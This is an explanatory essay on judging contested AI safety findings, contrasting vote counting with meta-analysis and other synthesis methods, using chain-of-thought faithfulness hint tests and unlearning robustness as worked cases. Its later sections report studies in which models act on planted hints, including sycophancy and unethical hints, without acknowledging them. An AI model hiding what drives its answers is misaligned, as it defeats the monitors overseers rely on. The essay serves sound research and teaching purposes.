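# Vote counting and weighted synthesis as ways to judge contested AI safety findings

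## Combining studies, and the two disputed claims

Research synthesis combines several studies of one question into a single judgement. Medicine has the most developed rules for it, because doctors must choose treatments based on trials that often disagree. AI safety research faces the same problem, but its rules are much newer. Teams testing whether a safety property holds report different answers, and a regulator or developer needs one answer to act on. Even a single set of data can produce different answers. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) examined how often language models, the programs behind chatbots, acknowledged a hint in their written reasoning. Three methods of labelling the same outputs gave 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%.

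Waiting until the studies agree is also risky. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Two disputed claims show the difficulty well. One is that a model's chain of thought is faithful. The other is that unlearning is robust.

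### Faithful reasoning

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. Suppose someone asks a model which of two used cars to buy, and mentions that their brother-in-law is selling the red one. The model recommends the red car, and its chain of thought discusses mileage, service history and boot space. The chain of thought is faithful if those considerations produced the recommendation, but unfaithful if the remark about the brother-in-law decided it and the chain of thought leaves that out, even if the stated reasons sound sensible.

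Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for treating it as a matter of degree because a yes-or-no standard may be impossible for any explanation to meet. Researchers still define it differently. Young uses a hint test, which adds a suggested answer to the prompt, and counts the reasoning as faithful if it acknowledges the hint as a factor in the answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, require that the model's internal activity encode the content of a reasoning step and that this encoding help cause the output. A model that routinely mentioned every hint could pass the hint test without meeting this stricter definition.

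Monitorability is a separate property. It is how well a monitor, often another language model, can predict or detect the model's behaviour by reading its written reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, illustrate the difference with long multiplication. A model that does not write down 2 × 2 = 4 has left out part of its computation, so its reasoning is not fully faithful, yet any monitor that can multiply will follow it. A monitor can also fail to understand relevant information that is written down. Some definitions cover more than the chain of thought. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) includes whatever an overseer can learn from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence.

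Safety researchers care about both properties because a readable chain of thought may reveal a plan to misbehave before the model carries it out. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect this on hard tasks: models of the standard design must use the written text as working memory for long sequences of reasoning. They also note that researchers have used faithfulness tests as a stand-in for monitorability, though those tests typically pose simple questions that a model may be able to answer without writing any reasoning.

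### Robust unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some knowledge or ability. Suppose a phone company trains a customer-service model on old emails and finds that it gives out a customer's home address. The company adjusts the model, which now replies that it does not know the address. The unlearning is robust if the model still does not give out the address when someone rephrases the question, asks in another language, or trains the model a little further on other emails.

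Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, define the goal of unlearning by comparison with an ideal model, one retrained from scratch on everything except the "forget set", here the emails containing the address. Unlearning aims to match that model's outputs as closely as possible without the computation that retraining requires. The model must therefore lose the address and keep everything else. One common method runs training in reverse on the forget set, which lowers the probability of those passages, while ordinary training on a "retain set" protects the model's other abilities.

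Much of the dispute depends on what "no longer has" means. *Removal* eliminates the data's influence on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while *suppression* only keeps the information out of the model's outputs. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) attributes confusion about legal compliance to treating the two as interchangeable. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks unlearning on three levels. At the lowest, the model withholds the knowledge under ordinary prompting, though its parameters may still contain it. At the middle level, the knowledge is weaker inside the model but not entirely gone. The highest level, true forgetting, has to withstand every class of attacker, including one who has a full copy of the parameters. Two teams can therefore both report that unlearning works when one means the lowest level and the other means the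 highest.

### What a single study measures

An invented example will introduce the statistical terms. Three teams want to know whether the instruction "mention everything that influenced you" makes a model more likely to mention a planted hint. Each team collects answers in which the model followed the hint, half with the instruction and half without, and calculates the share of each half that mentions the hint. Teams A and B test the same model, and Team C tests a different one.

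| Team | Answers per condition | Without instruction | With instruction | Effect estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50% | 60% | +10 points | 7.0 | −3.7 to +23.7 |
| B | 900 | 50% | 60% | +10 points | 2.3 | +5.4 to +14.6 |
| C | 900 | 50% | 48% | −2 points | 2.4 | −6.6 to +2.6 |

The *effect estimate* is the number a study reports for what it measured, here a difference between two rates. If Team A had picked another hundred questions, it would have found a somewhat different number. This chance variation is *sampling error*, and the *standard error* is its typical size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas for tests of language models. For a single rate p from n answers, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a difference between two separate samples, it is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.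 Team A's is √(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.07, or 7 percentage points. Team B has nine times as many answers, which divides the standard error by three. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Over many repetitions, about 95% of intervals built this way contain the true value.

A result is *statistically significant* at the usual 5% level when that interval excludes zero. Both teams found exactly the same effect, but only Team B's result is significant, which is why counting significant results can mislead. The teams differ in *power*, the probability that a study will find a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. If the true effect is 10 points, Team A had a power of about 30% and Team B about 99%. A team would need roughly 385 answers per condition to reach the customary 80%.

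Team C's estimate, however, is 12 points below Team B's, and sampling error alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in ten thousand, so the two models very probably respond differently to the instruction. Statisticians call real differences between the quantities that studies measure *heterogeneity*, and collecting more answers will not remove it.

Heterogeneity often reflects an unstated difference in the *estimand*, the exact quantity a study is meant to measure, which its designers should fix before they collect any data. "The effect of the instruction on this model" and "the average effect across current models" are different estimands. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, two estimands that an ordinary test score can be read as measuring.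 The second carries more uncertainty because it also depends on which questions the benchmark's designers happened to choose. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

### Ways to combine studies

The simplest way to combine studies is to count them. Vote counting by significance compares the number of studies with and without a statistically significant result and adopts the verdict of the larger group. Among the three invented teams, the instruction loses two to one. Vote counting by direction uses only the direction of each estimate, and the instruction wins two to one. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the handbook that governs Cochrane's medical reviews, call the first method "unacceptable". They allow the second where studies report little beyond a direction, but warn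 that it ignores the size of both the effects and the studies.

Meta-analysis combines the effect estimates themselves, usually giving more weight to studies with smaller standard errors. Its simplest form would give Team B nine times the weight of Team A and produce a combined estimate of +4.4 points for all three studies, which is precise but fits neither of the two models.

To grade evidence, reviewers first assess each study's risk of bias, meaning how far its design or reporting might have pushed the result systematically in one direction. They then use GRADE, a system that originated in medicine, to rate the certainty of the whole body of evidence for one claim as high, moderate, low or very low. Structured expert elicitation instead uses a fixed procedure to collect and combine experts' numerical judgements, with their uncertainty. It is most attractive where studies are scarce or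 cannot exist yet. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, included forecasts of AI capabilities that they developed with the Forecasting Research Institute.

### Four kinds of claim

No method can be judged until the claim is clear, and statements that sound alike in conversation can differ in what would prove them.

| Kind of claim | Example | What supports it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
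| Average | "Models mention hints 70% of the time" | A precise estimate near 70% over a fair sample of models | A precise estimate well away from 70% |
| Share of cases | "Most models do" | More than half of a fair sample of models | Half or fewer of a fair sample |
| Existence | "Some model hides its reasons" | One sound demonstration | Only an exhaustive search |
| Worst case | "No feasible effort restores the knowledge" | Failure of strong and varied attempts | One sound, affordable success |

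The average rate across models and the share of models above a threshold can support opposite conclusions. Suppose six of ten models mention hints 55% of the time and the other four mention them 5% of the time. Most of the models mention hints more often than not, but the average rate is 35%. Neither figure is much use to a company that has deployed one of the four models with the 5% rate.

The number of negative studies hardly matters for an existence claim. Li and colleagues make this point about their own search for a compact mechanism behind one behaviour. Seven analyses failed to isolate one, but the team does not conclude that none exists. An existence claim depends on whether the positive finding is sound. If twenty teams test for an effect that is not there, there is a 64% chance that at least one will get a significant result at the 5% level, so a lone positive result needs replication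 before anyone builds on it.

A worst-case robustness claim is that no feasible attack can recover the knowledge a model was trained to unlearn. Suppose twenty teams attack such a model and nineteen recover nothing. A majority vote would favour robustness, and an average might too, but the claim is false if the twentieth team really did recover the knowledge with modest resources. The same results give decent support to the weaker claim that most attacks fail. A worst-case claim also needs a numerical limit on what counts as feasible, in computing time or training examples. Since anyone can teach a model a fact afresh, the fair comparison is with a model that never saw the fact.

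The methods differ in a similar way. In McKenzie and Brennan's scheme, meta-analysis estimates an average effect, vote counting by direction tests whether there is any evidence of an effect, and combining the studies' P values (their measures of statistical significance) tests whether there is an effect in at least one study. A rule that suits one kind of claim can therefore fail completely on another, even when the reviewer applies it correctly.

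### Why machine-learning evidence is awkward

Medical reviewers developed these methods for trials with many independent hospitals, standard outcomes and treatments that stay the same for decades. Research on language models has few of these features. Relatively few groups do the work, and some of them also build the models. Limited access also restricts which models researchers can compare. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI compared its own models with only three from other developers, chosen from those that give access to the full chain of thought.

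Much of the literature consists of preprints, posted before peer review, and the reporting is often incomplete. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without a standard error, a study cannot be weighted properly in a meta-analysis. Their own survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety gives no pooled estimate because the tests, threat models and judging methods differed too much for one to be meaningful. They also avoided vote counting and instead looked for differences in protocol that might explain each disagreement.

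Studies lack a shared outcome measure, and they also differ in how they label individual answers. Many teams use a judge model, a language model that labels the outputs of other models. *Demo* (2025) tested such judges on answers to medical queries and found weak agreement among them. A statistically significant result from one judge could differ substantially from the results of others.

Models also change faster than the evidence about them is updated. A two-year-old hint test may concern a model that its developer has since withdrawn, whereas a ten-year-old drug trial still concerns the same molecule that pharmacists sell today. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for using language models in psychology, treats generalisation across prompts, tasks, model families and model versions as separate questions that each need their own test.

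Data are also easier to collect in AI safety than in medicine. A hospital that wants 900 more patients may need years to find them, while a team with a budget for computing can collect 900 more answers in an afternoon. The extra answers shrink the standard error, but only for the estimand they address. Miller works through a case in which repeating the same questions can remove at most two-thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error), since the rest comes from the choice of questions. Treating related questions as independent also understates the standard error. On one reading test, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *How many prompts, models, and runs* (2026) finds a similar problem in simulated ratings. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt had a reliability of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the figure fell to 0.74 once the choice of prompt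 and model counted as a source of error. Extra runs added little precision, and most of the gain came from spreading the same effort over more prompts and models. A team that runs 50,000 prompts on a single model will therefore report a tiny standard error, and a meta-analysis that weights studies by that number alone will let one model dominate a conclusion about all models.

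## Proofs and simulations: when counting studies misleads

Education researchers worked out much of the case against counting in the 1970s, when some of their questions had attracted too many studies for a reader to weigh one by one. A typical review listed the positive and negative findings and then called for more research. In *Accumulating evidence*, Light and Smith (1971) described how reviewers who wanted a verdict usually reached one. They sorted the studies into significantly positive, significantly negative and not significant, and took the largest group as the verdict. Light and Smith criticized this rule and wanted reviewers to look for the reasons behind conflicting results.

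Gene Glass proposed a replacement, which he named "meta-analysis", in a presidential address to the American Educational Research Association, published as *Primary, secondary and meta-analysis of research* (1976). He called it "a rigorous alternative to the casual, narrative discussions of research studies". According to *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), Glass was especially worried about reviewers who used significance to pick the results they wanted. The psychologist Hans Eysenck criticized meta-analysis as "mega-silliness" in 1978.

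In *Vote-counting methods in research synthesis* (1980), the statisticians Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin showed mathematically that counting how many studies found a statistically significant result can become less reliable as studies accumulate.

### Why more studies can make the count worse

Suppose that telling a model to mention everything that influenced it really does make it mention hints more often, and that k independent teams test this. Each team has the same power p. The number of significant results, X, then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in k tosses of a biased coin:

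P(X = x) = [k! / (x! (k − x)!)] × pˣ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ˣ

A reviewer who follows the majority reaches the right verdict only if X is greater than k/2. The probability of a right verdict is the sum of the probabilities of every value x greater than k/2.

| Studies (k) | Significant results needed | Chance of a correct verdict if power is 0.4 | If power is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6 | 24.7% | 75.3% |
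| 51 | 26 | 7.4% | 92.6% |
| 101 | 51 | 2.1% | 97.9% |

The share of significant results, X/k, has a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/k). With 11 studies and a power of 0.4, the standard deviation is about 15 percentage points, so the share quite often exceeds half by chance. With 101 studies, it is only about 5 points, so this rarely happens. As k grows without limit, the share converges to 40% and the reviewer is certain to miss a real effect. Statisticians call a method inconsistent when it does not reach the right answer even with unlimited data. Viechtbauer's lecture slides, *An introduction to meta-analysis*, apply the term to vote counting with low-powered studies.

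Lowering the threshold helps only if the studies' power exceeds the new threshold. A reviewer who requires just a third of the studies to be significant will still miss a real effect in the long run if each study's power is below a third, as Team A's was in the earlier example. If the studies differ in power, their average power replaces p.

The majority rule also discards strong evidence. If the instruction had no effect, about 2.5% of the studies, or two or three out of 101, would still be significantly positive by chance. Forty significantly positive studies would therefore be overwhelming evidence that the instruction has an effect, but they would fall short of a majority. Averaging the effect estimates avoids this problem. If the 11 studies in the table all measure the same effect with equal precision, their average will be statistically significant about 99.99% of the time.

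A power of 0.4 is not unusually low. Bakdash and colleagues re-examined 38 papers on whether people who are more aware of what is going on around them perform better at tasks. The median sample was 24 people and the average correlation was 0.29, which gave a single test a power of 0.41. In *The Vote Counting Trap*, Del Re simulates studies of 68 people drawn from a population with a true correlation of 0.22. About half of the studies come out significant. Many readers would call that literature inconsistent, although every study measures the same effect.

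The vote can even be unanimous and wrong. *Why vote-counting is bad*, a section of an online statistics textbook, describes three small studies with similar estimates, each too imprecise to be significant on its own. If three studies each got Team A's result, a rise of 10 points with an interval that includes zero, the count would be three to nil against the instruction. Their average would also be 10 points, but its interval would run from +2.1 to +17.9, which excludes zero.

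### How small studies can outvote a large one

Counting by significance can also favour an effect that probably does not exist. In an example from the same textbook, two studies with 50 participants between them find large, significant effects, while a third with 550 finds an effect close to zero. The count is two to one in favour, though the third study had more than nine-tenths of the participants.

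Hint tests could produce the same pattern. Suppose two teams each collect 25 answers per condition, and both find that the share mentioning the hint rises from 36% to 68%. A third team collects 900 answers per condition and finds a share of 50% in both conditions. Both small studies are statistically significant, so a vote count favors an effect two to one. A meta-analysis of all three estimates the effect at +1.9 percentage points, with an interval from −2.6 to +6.4.

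When votes depend on statistical significance, a small study counts as support only if its estimated effect is large. With 25 answers per condition and rates near 50%, a difference must be about 28 percentage points to be significant. If the true effect is 5 points, every significant study of that size overstates it more than fivefold. When journals or authors leave out non-significant results, the remaining votes come mostly from exaggerated findings.

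Bakdash and colleagues measured this exaggeration in their 38 papers. They were responding to an earlier synthesis that gave a paper full marks if it contained at least one significant result in the expected direction, so a paper with one success in ten tests scored the same as a paper with ten. Even if there were no effect, a paper with ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of earning full marks. The earlier synthesis also averaged only the significant and nearly significant correlations. Their mean was 0.46, which was 56% higher than the mean of all the reported results.

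Reviewers of AI safety research could easily apply the at-least-one rule without noticing, because a single paper often tests many models. If three of the ten models in a paper hid their use of a hint, a reviewer might record one vote for "models hide their reasons". That vote is reasonable if the claim is that at least one model does so, but the reader learns very little from it about how many do.

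### Counting by direction

Counting studies by the direction of their estimates avoids the significance threshold. If there is no effect in any study, about half the estimates should fall on each side of zero. The reviewer can therefore test the split like a series of coin tosses, using the *sign test*. Its P value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if every toss were fair.

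McKenzie and Brennan work through an example with invented data, loosely based on a real review of maternity care. Fifteen trials compare women's satisfaction under midwife-led care and other arrangements. Three do not report a direction, and 10 of the remaining 12 favour midwife-led care. Twelve tosses of a fair coin have 4,096 equally likely sequences, of which 66 + 12 + 1 = 79 contain at least 10 heads. Doubling that count to include equally uneven splits the other way gives P = 158/4,096 = 0.039.

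The reviewer can also estimate the proportion of effects that favour the treatment. It is u/n, where u is the number of favourable effects and n the number of studies, here 10/12 or 83%. The usual formula for an interval works badly with so few studies and would put the upper limit at 104%. The Wilson interval stays between 0 and 100%. With p̂ = u/n and z = 1.96, its limits are:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

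For 10 out of 12, this gives a range of 55% to 95%, so the true share of favourable effects could be anywhere from slightly more than half to nearly all. One study can also change the result considerably. If nine trials rather than ten had favoured midwives, P would have been 0.15.

Counting the same 12 trials by statistical significance would have given the opposite verdict, "no effect", because only four had P values below 0.05.

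Each of the 11 studies with a power of 0.4 has only a 40% chance of being significant but about a 96% chance of pointing the right way. The sign test, which counts only directions, would therefore detect the effect about 92% of the time, compared with 25% for requiring a majority of significant results and almost 100% for averaging the estimates. With fewer than six studies, however, the sign test cannot reach the 5% level, because P is 0.0625 even when five out of five agree. Many questions in AI safety do not yet have six independent studies.

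Ten favourable trials out of 12 produce the same 83% whether midwives raise satisfaction by one percentage point or by forty, so the sign test cannot show whether the average effect is large enough to matter to a patient or a hospital. It also gives a trial of 65 women the same vote as one of nearly 2,000. McKenzie and Brennan get some information about the size of the effect from the trials' effect estimates. Across all 15 trials, the median odds ratio is 1.32, where 1 means no difference, which suggests a modest benefit.

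Counting the same studies in two ways can also produce contradictory summaries. *Vote Counting Is Dead (Except When It Isn't)*, a blog post on reviews in ecology, simulates 30 studies whose true effects vary widely around an average of 0.3. Eighteen estimates are positive but only eight are significant, so one reviewer could write that most studies suggest a positive effect and another that most found no significant effect. A sign test on the 18 to 12 split gives P = 0.36, and a meta-analysis of the same data puts the average at 0.23, with an interval that just includes zero. The prediction interval, the range expected to contain the true effect in a new and similar setting, runs from −0.83 to 1.29. The treatment could therefore plausibly help or harm in the next setting, which no count of the 30 studies shows.

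### Objections to the sign test

A deeper objection to the coin-toss model is that its binomial distribution requires every study to have the same chance of a positive estimate. Nikolakopoulos (2020), in *Misuse of the sign test in narrative synthesis of evidence*, points out that this chance depends on each study's sample size and true effect. For a simple study of a single group, it is Φ(√N × δ), where N is the sample size, δ is the true effect in standard deviations, and Φ converts the result into a probability from the normal curve. If δ is zero in every study, each chance is exactly 50% and the test is valid. If there are real effects of different sizes, the chances differ between studies, which the model doesn't allow.

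Nikolakopoulos uses the 12 maternity trials again to show how vote counting can mislead. Suppose seven studies have positive true effects, but the studies are so small, or the effects so weak, that each has only a 55% chance of a positive estimate. The other five have negative true effects, and each has a 5% chance of a positive estimate. Although most of the true effects are positive, the sign test indicates a negative effect 12.6% of the time and a positive one less than 0.1% of the time. If instead ten of the 12 true effects are positive and the chances stay the same, a 95% Wilson interval contains the correct proportion of positive effects only about 12% of the time.

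Nikolakopoulos acknowledges that these scenarios are extreme. They are more plausible when reviewers combine different outcomes, or when an instruction helps one family of models and harms another. In such cases a low P value is still evidence that at least one effect is not zero, but it is poor evidence about how many effects are positive.

Studies with mixed results are also hard to count. *The effect direction plot revisited* (Hilton Boon and Thomson, 2020) revised a 2013 chart that uses arrows to show the direction of each study's results and also shows the study's size and quality. If a study reports several related outcomes, it gets an upward or downward arrow only if at least 70% of them point the same way. Otherwise the reviewer marks it as unclear. Hilton Boon and Thomson applied this method to studies of warmer, more energy-efficient housing. For respiratory health, five studies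 were positive, one was negative and four were unclear. The sign test had to leave out the four unclear studies and gave P = 0.22.

Leaving out studies with conflicting findings can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Hilton Boon and Thomson imagine 20 studies, of which eight are positive, one is negative and 11 are conflicting. The sign test uses only the nine positive and negative studies and gives P = 0.039, the same figure as in the maternity example, even though more than half of the studies had no clear direction. The chart at least shows all 20 studies.

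Reviewers therefore have to decide what counts as one vote, and the choice can affect the conclusion. In 2024 one group tested several versions of vote counting on 40 articles about diet in pregnancy and children's neurocognitive development. The articles contained 436 results, of which 156 concerned cognitive development. The group first counted every result separately, which gave articles with more results more influence. They then gave each article one vote and tried two thresholds for deciding its direction.

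| Counting rule | Favoured higher exposure | Favoured lower exposure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every result counts | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| One vote per article, more than 50% of its results must agree | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| One vote per article, more than 70% must agree | 43% | 14% | 43% |

A reader of the middle row might conclude that higher exposure is better for children, but the last row uses the same articles and leaves the question open. A review of language models would face the same choice whenever one paper tests 20 models and another tests two. McKenzie and Brennan advise including only one result per study in a synthesis. Reviewers can also prevent some of the problem by choosing their rule before they see the results.

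### Combining P values

Some studies report a P value but no effect estimate. The statistician Ronald Fisher devised a way to combine these, which had appeared in print by 1932. It relies on the fact that if a study's true effect is zero, its P value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The quantity −2 ln P then follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, a standard curve whose shape statisticians know exactly. Adding up k independent studies gives:

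χ² = −2 × (ln P₁ + ln P₂ + … + ln Pₖ)

If there is no effect in any study, this total follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom and averages 2k. Small P values increase it. In an example by Viechtbauer, three studies have P values of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.30. The total is 15.28 on six degrees of freedom, which gives a combined P value of 0.018. Only one of the three studies was significant, so the result of a majority vote would have been no effect.

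An ordinary two-sided P value is small whether the effect is strongly positive or strongly negative, so two studies with strong effects in opposite directions would appear to support each other. McKenzie and Brennan therefore convert each P value to a one-sided value, using P/2 if the effect is in the expected direction and 1 − P/2 if it is in the opposite direction.

Even then, the conclusion is weak. The method tests the assumption that the effect is zero in every study, and a single exception makes that assumption false. Suppose four of five studies estimate an effect of exactly zero, each with a one-sided P value of 0.5, and the fifth has a P value of 0.0005. The combined P value is 0.023. A reviewer could say there is evidence of an effect in at least one study, but not that the effect is general, typical or large enough to matter.

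The combined result of the maternity trials depends heavily on a few of them. Thirteen trials have usable P values, which give a total of 82.3 on 26 degrees of freedom and a combined P value below 0.001. Two trials with very small P values contribute about 30 of that total. When McKenzie and Brennan keep only the three trials with a low risk of bias, the combined P value rises to 0.31.

Fisher's method suits an existence claim, such as "some model hides its reasons", better than a claim about an average. But one study with a faulty judge model could produce a P value small enough to make the combined result significant on its own, so a reviewer would still have to check whether the most extreme study is sound.

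### Cochrane's ranking and undeclared counts

McKenzie and Brennan rank the methods by how much each can support, which depends largely on how much the original studies reported.

| Method | What each study must report | Question it can answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | Effect estimate and its precision | What is the average effect, and how much does it vary? | Preferable |
| Median and range of effects | Effect estimate | How widely do the observed effects vary? | Acceptable |
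| Combining P values | P value and direction | Is there an effect in at least one study? | Acceptable |
| Counting by direction | Direction | Is there any evidence of an effect? | Acceptable |
| Counting by significance | Significant or not | None reliably | Unacceptable |

They also reject counts based on subjective mixtures of direction, size and significance. One medical review, for example, used statistical significance where studies reported it, and otherwise counted any change over 10% as an effect.

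Reviewers often count votes because the studies seem too different for a meta-analysis. McKenzie and Brennan do not think this is a sufficient reason, since the same objection applies to the alternatives to meta-analysis. If two hint tests measure such different things that their average would be meaningless, adding up their votes seems no better.

Reviewers often count votes without saying so, which McKenzie and Brennan call unintentional vote counting. Readers take phrases like "most studies find" or "3 of 10 studies showed an improvement" as description, but they are a synthesis that gives each study one vote. Readers also can't tell whether "find" means a significant result, a positive estimate or the author's own conclusion. Some reviewers say that their studies are too varied to combine, then report what the majority found.

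Such tallies also reach policymakers. EdChoice, an American organisation that promotes school choice, published a 2023 report on programmes that give families public money for private schooling. The National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado (NEPC, 2023) wrote that EdChoice claimed school choice "works" because more of the studies in the report were positive than negative, and called this approach simplistic and flawed.

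Campbell, McKenzie and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews*, wrote a reporting guideline to make these methods visible. They estimate that 32% of health reviews of interventions do no meta-analysis, and many of those describe their method only as "narrative synthesis". SWiM has nine items. Reviewers should explain:

- how they grouped the studies, and why
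- which common measure they used, such as an odds ratio or a direction
- how they combined the results
- how they chose which studies to give priority
- how they looked for reasons why results differed
- how they judged the certainty of the findings
- how they displayed the data
- what they found, in words that match the question their method can answer
- what the limitations of the synthesis are

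SWiM's eighth item would rule out much loose writing, because a team that has counted directions may report evidence of an effect but not an average benefit. But SWiM covers only reporting, so a reviewer could follow all nine items and still have chosen a poor method, though readers would at least be able to see that.

### When counting is still useful

Bushman and Wang (2009), in *Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis*, make the main case for still using vote counting. They agree that the conventional method is "crude, flawed, and worthless", but argue that better versions can recover information from studies that report too little for a meta-analysis. Leaving those studies out can bias the synthesis, especially if authors tend to omit the details of disappointing results.

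Their approach treats a count as indirect evidence of the effect's size. Suppose 20 teams each run a study like Team A's, with a standard error of 7 points, but report only the direction. The larger the true effect, the more of them should be positive. If they all measure the same effect, the size that best fits the count is 7 × Φ⁻¹(u/n), where Φ⁻¹ reverses the conversion Nikolakopoulos used. Eighteen positive results out of 20 imply an effect of about 9 points, with a range of roughly 4 to 13. If the teams had reported their estimates, the average would have had a margin of about 3 points either way. If all 20 results were positive, the formula would give no finite answer, because any sufficiently large effect would fit.

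Bushman and Wang would therefore use effect estimates from every study that reports them, and use counts only for the rest. Reviewers can then combine the two results into one estimate. Bushman and Wang recommend relying on counts alone only when no study reports enough to calculate an effect size. Nikolakopoulos is more sceptical and suggests that reviewers who have only the direction of each effect might do better to chart the directions and make no statement about significance.

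Reviewers of AI safety studies should rarely have only the direction of each result. Hint tests and unlearning tests usually produce a rate from a known number of answers, which is enough to calculate a basic standard error even if the paper does not report one. That standard error may be too small when the questions are related, but it still gives a reviewer more information than a vote for or against the finding.

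## Experiments on whether written reasoning is faithful

Reported rates of chain-of-thought faithfulness come from four kinds of experiment, and a model can do well in one and badly in another.

| Design | What researchers do | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hint test | Add a suggested answer to the prompt | Whether the reasoning mentions a known influence |
| Intervention on the reasoning | Delete, corrupt or unlearn part of the reasoning | Whether the answer depends on that part |
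| Monitorability test | Show the reasoning to a monitor | Whether the monitor can detect a known behaviour |
| Observation of training | Track a model while its developer trains it | Whether a behaviour and its mention change together |

### Hint tests

The hint test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin and colleagues (2023). They put cues into prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an expert or arranging the worked examples so that the correct option always had the same letter. The cues changed many of the models' answers, but the models rarely mentioned them in their reasoning.

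Later teams ask each question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a different answer. They keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint probably caused the switch, and calculate what share of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to two models that write long chains of thought before answering. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, two standard exams for language models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

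Two models are a small sample, so *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They come from nine families and have between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 300 questions from MMLU and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of the hinted runs, or about 29%.

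The acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young found that a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. This finding is tentative because six of the nine families have only one model in the study, so an apparent family effect may be specific to that model.

The result also depends on which text the researcher checks. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress any mention of it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and usually give only the conclusion.

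The kind of hint may matter even more. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logical puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A team that used only harmful hints would have concluded that DeepSeek-R1 was almost always faithful, while a team that used only helpful ones would have concluded that it almost never was.

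### Three classifiers, one set of answers

Every hint test needs a rule for deciding whether a chain of thought acknowledges the hint. In the companion study of measurement, Young applied three rules to the same 10,276 cases:

- A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", gave 74.4%.
- A pipeline used the same search, then let a panel of three language models vote on the cases it had missed. This gave 82.6%.
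- A single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. This gave 69.7%.

The pipeline counts every acknowledgement that the search finds and can only add more, so its rate had to be at least as high as the search's. The Sonnet judge applied a different standard, and its disagreement with the pipeline depended heavily on the type of hint.

| Type of hint | Cases | Pipeline | Sonnet judge | Same label | Kappa |
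|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (someone suggests an answer) | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 0.06 |
| Consistency (the model supposedly gave this answer before) | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 50.9% | 0.11 |
| Metadata (data attached to the question contain the answer) | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 0.36 |
| Unethical (the answer comes from improperly obtained information) | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 0.35 |
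| Grader (the answer appears in the marking scheme) | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 80.8% | 0.42 |

Cohen's kappa, in the last column, measures how far two classifiers agree beyond what chance would produce. Two careless classifiers that each label 95% of cases as "acknowledged" will agree about 90% of the time even if neither reads the text. Kappa removes this effect:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases that both classifiers labeled the same way, and pₑ is the share expected to match if they assigned labels independently. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common convention, values up to 0.20 count as slight agreement and values from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate.

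The counts for sycophancy hints show how the calculation works.

| | Sonnet: acknowledged | Sonnet: not acknowledged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: acknowledged | 1,095 | 883 | 1,978 |
| Pipeline: not acknowledged | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 1,097 | 937 | 2,034 |

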